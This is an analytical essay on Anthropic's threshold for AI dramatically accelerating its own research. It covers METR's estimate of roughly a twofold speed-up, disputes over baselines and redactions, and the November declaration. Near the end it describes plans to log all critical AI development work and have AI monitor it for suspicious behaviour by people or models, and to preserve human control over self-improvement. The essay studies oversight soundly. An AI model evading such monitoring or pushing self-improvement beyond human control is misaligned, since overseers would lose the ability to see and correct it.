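Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. After rewriting the whole policy in February 2026, it revised the threshold again in April and in July. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, though some altered the substance.

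Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but a decline in other sources of progress offsets the gain. For example, if AI doubles a pace that would otherwise have halved, overall progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wants the threshold to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and it acknowledged that this had been difficult to define.

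The choice makes sense for that purpose, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without raising this alarm. Similarly, an agency that watched only total deaths could miss a new disease if deaths from an old one fell by the same amount.

The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the data cut-off for Anthropic's next risk report. Publishing the result under both wordings would have shown whether the change affected the outcome.

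### A factor just below two

In that report, published on 14 August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. But Anthropic had become less confident in its estimate because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development in general.

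The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

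"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A health agency with a threshold of 100 cases would mislead people in the same way if it counted 98 and announced only that the number was below 100.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

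The rest of the sequence took 16 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | In its first filing, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | In an amended filing, it adds that this has already happened to it once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
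| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report and a separate assessment of the acceleration |
| 9 November | In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judges that this model has not met the threshold, but calls the judgement uncertain |
| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic declares the threshold met |

The last two statements are consistent because the system card is about one model, while Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

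The determination came 118 days after the cut-off date for the August report. If Anthropic was already improving its models at twice the old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in almost eight months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of the acceleration was much more thorough than its review of the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

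METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, but it neither asked for nor received access to the models. It dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz observes that, with only public models, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of the newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

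The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
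| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. This is why the results of the alternative analyses span a wider range. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence that METR could not publish.

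METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably been important in late 2025. The interviews illustrate how hard it is to separate these causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

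Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

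With so much missing, readers have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than usual. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

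### Three ways to choose the baseline

The result depends heavily on which period METR compares with. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, almost at the start of METR's baseline. Compared with the years before April 2024, the current pace could be about 3.6 times as fast (1.9 × 1.9), though this figure is rough because it combines two different indices.

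Under Anthropic's rule, the later, faster baseline is the right one, provided that AI contributed little to research at the time. If AI was already helping substantially in 2025, that baseline includes part of the effect METR was trying to measure, and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9. Similarly, an old outbreak left in the baseline data hides a new one. Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI.

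The 2024 acceleration also shows that progress can almost double in speed without AI doing the research. Epoch AI linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress clearly sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, but several curves fitted the data well, so it could not settle on a precise rate. Because a doubling can have causes other than automation, Anthropic's alarm also needs good evidence about the cause. METR's 80% is a subjective estimate, and much of the evidence behind it is redacted.

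A baseline can also be too slow. Including every developer's models cuts the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate its later gains. In the second case, the true acceleration at Anthropic may be well short of a doubling.

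The other baseline in the rule, the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, is even harder to apply. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, because hiring and other factors have also helped. The actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. With this baseline and the same 80% share, Anthropic would not meet the threshold until it was progressing about 2.7 times as fast as before.

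Anthropic may not intend anything so strict. The rule requires only that automation "plausibly" accounts for a "substantial" part of the doubling, which would be an odd condition if AI had to cause a doubling by itself. But the difference between 2 and 2.7 is larger than most of the disagreements about the data, and a worked example in the policy could make clear which figure applies.

### Late evidence and the word "expect"

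A change of pace takes time to show up in benchmark scores. Mowshowitz estimated progress on AECI at about 1.5 points a month, or 18 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 9.5 points a year. Three months after a sudden change to the faster rate, a new model would score only about two points above the old trend. On Epoch AI's public index, the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a two-point gap could easily be noise.

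The scores also describe finished models, whose developers did much of the research months earlier. By the time a new trend is clear, AI may already have helped build the next generation of models. Zinner quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

An index can also understate gains in research ability. An unreleased Anthropic model, called Model 2, scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on AECI. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally, and Mowshowitz suggested that the company might have left out general skills the model did not need. In that case, AECI would understate the model's value for research.

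Anthropic's rule accounts for late evidence by letting the company raise the alarm over progress it expects. This resembles a nowcast, except that a health agency can compare its nowcast with the final count a few weeks later. Anthropic has not publicly stated which future models it was considering, how much acceleration it expected from them or when it expected it. METR saw forecasts for future models, but the redactions prevented it from describing them.

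So nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the alarm was right. Anthropic could fix this without helping its competitors by giving a dated forecast to an outside evaluator, who would publish it with the actual results a year later. By then the details would probably have lost most of their commercial value.

### How likely it was that the pace had doubled

The threshold is exactly 2, but the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. Estimating the probability that the true figure is above 2 is therefore more useful than checking whether the best estimate is.

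Mowshowitz described METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but METR gave it no confidence level, so the table shows results for three possible levels. The calculations use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each doubling is the same distance, with a width based on METR's range.

| Best estimate | If the range is an 80% interval | If 90% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
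| 1.4 | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.9 | 44% | 42% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a best estimate of 1.9, the chance that the pace had at least doubled is about 40% whichever level is right. The choice of data matters much more. At the 90% level, using data on all developers' models instead of only Anthropic's reduces the chance from 42% to 8%.

The word "expect" could easily change whether the threshold is met. If Anthropic privately forecast a pace of 2.3 times the baseline, with the same uncertainty, the chance of exceeding 2 would be 71%. A forecast should have a wider range than a measurement, which would bring this figure closer to 50%.

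Under the cost-ratio rule, the alarm is worth raising if a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm. The next table applies the rule to the estimates available at different times, using the 90% reading throughout. Mowshowitz quotes the two figures from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The figures come from different measures, so they don't form a trend.

| Estimate | Size | Chance of a doubling | Raise the alarm if a miss is worse by a factor of |
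|---|---|---|---|
| Private August report, METR's calculation | 1.97 | 48% | 1.1 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | At least 13% | 7 or less |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 | 26% | 3 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 42% | 1.4 |
| METR's analysis with all developers | 1.4 | 8% | 11 |

Someone who thought a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should have declared the threshold met in August. Even a best estimate of about 1.44 would have been enough. Anthropic believed its August figure was probably too high, which would lower the 48%, but the decision would change only if that probability fell below 10%.

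The right ratio depends on the response it triggers. Keeping better records of what AI systems do inside the company, or inviting outside reviewers, does little harm if the alarm is false. Stopping development would harm Anthropic far more, so the company would reasonably want stronger evidence first. A single threshold at 2 can't suit both responses. An earlier threshold of the kind the policy suggests would let Anthropic start the record-keeping or outside review at, say, 1.5.

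These probabilities cover only the doubling. Anthropic's rule also requires a plausible link to automation and a likely further acceleration, so the chance that all three conditions held was lower.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) is more definite than METR and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as productive.

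The argument separates progress in computing power from progress in algorithms. Only algorithmic progress speeds up, so it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate of progress, much as in the policy's 81-fold example. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of the work. Without more computing power, doubling progress would then take four times as much work, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required boost keeps growing, and Cotra estimates it at roughly tenfold.

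In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the estimate of ten. But people voted by choosing emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The estimate of ten is also sensitive to the assumption about equal importance. If progress grew with the amount of work raised to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take only about five times as much work, compared with 39 times as much at a power of 0.3.

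Brinsa cautions that people who feel 12 times as productive are not building models 12 times as fast. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for a training run. Similarly, in Cotra's model, a roughly tenfold gain in productivity only doubles the pace of progress.

They differ more over what comes next. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training; staff described only "signs of life".

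Forecasters have also underestimated the pace before. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence. A subpoena would let someone other than Anthropic and METR examine the forecasts without revealing them to competitors.

### What the declaration changed

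The policy does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down when it meets this threshold. The company plans instead to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious research into security, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports with outside review.

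The records address a danger Anthropic warned of in its filing. As Claude takes over more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes". If staff no longer understand how Claude builds the next model, they are less likely to notice when progress accelerates again.

Anthropic's firmer obligations depend on whether it has a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. It must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. Its promises to delay development in certain competitive situations apply only if it or its competitors have such a model or soon will. Because Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall pace, it has not identified any existing model as highly capable, so it is unclear which of these obligations now apply.

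Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic announced the six-week delay on 30 November, after the determination, but gave security against hacking as the reason.

*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports from the 2 November filing that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Such a change would go further than any of the existing plans by limiting what Anthropic does with a dangerous capability, whereas the present threshold mainly leads to more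 monitoring and reporting.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if that effort fails. An outbreak is bad news for the country that reports it, but an acceleration in research may attract investors to Anthropic. The company therefore had reason to play down the acceleration in a safety report and to emphasise it in a prospectus. US law penalises misleading statements to investors, which makes the November declaration more credible, but the declaration is still no substitute for the forecasts behind it.
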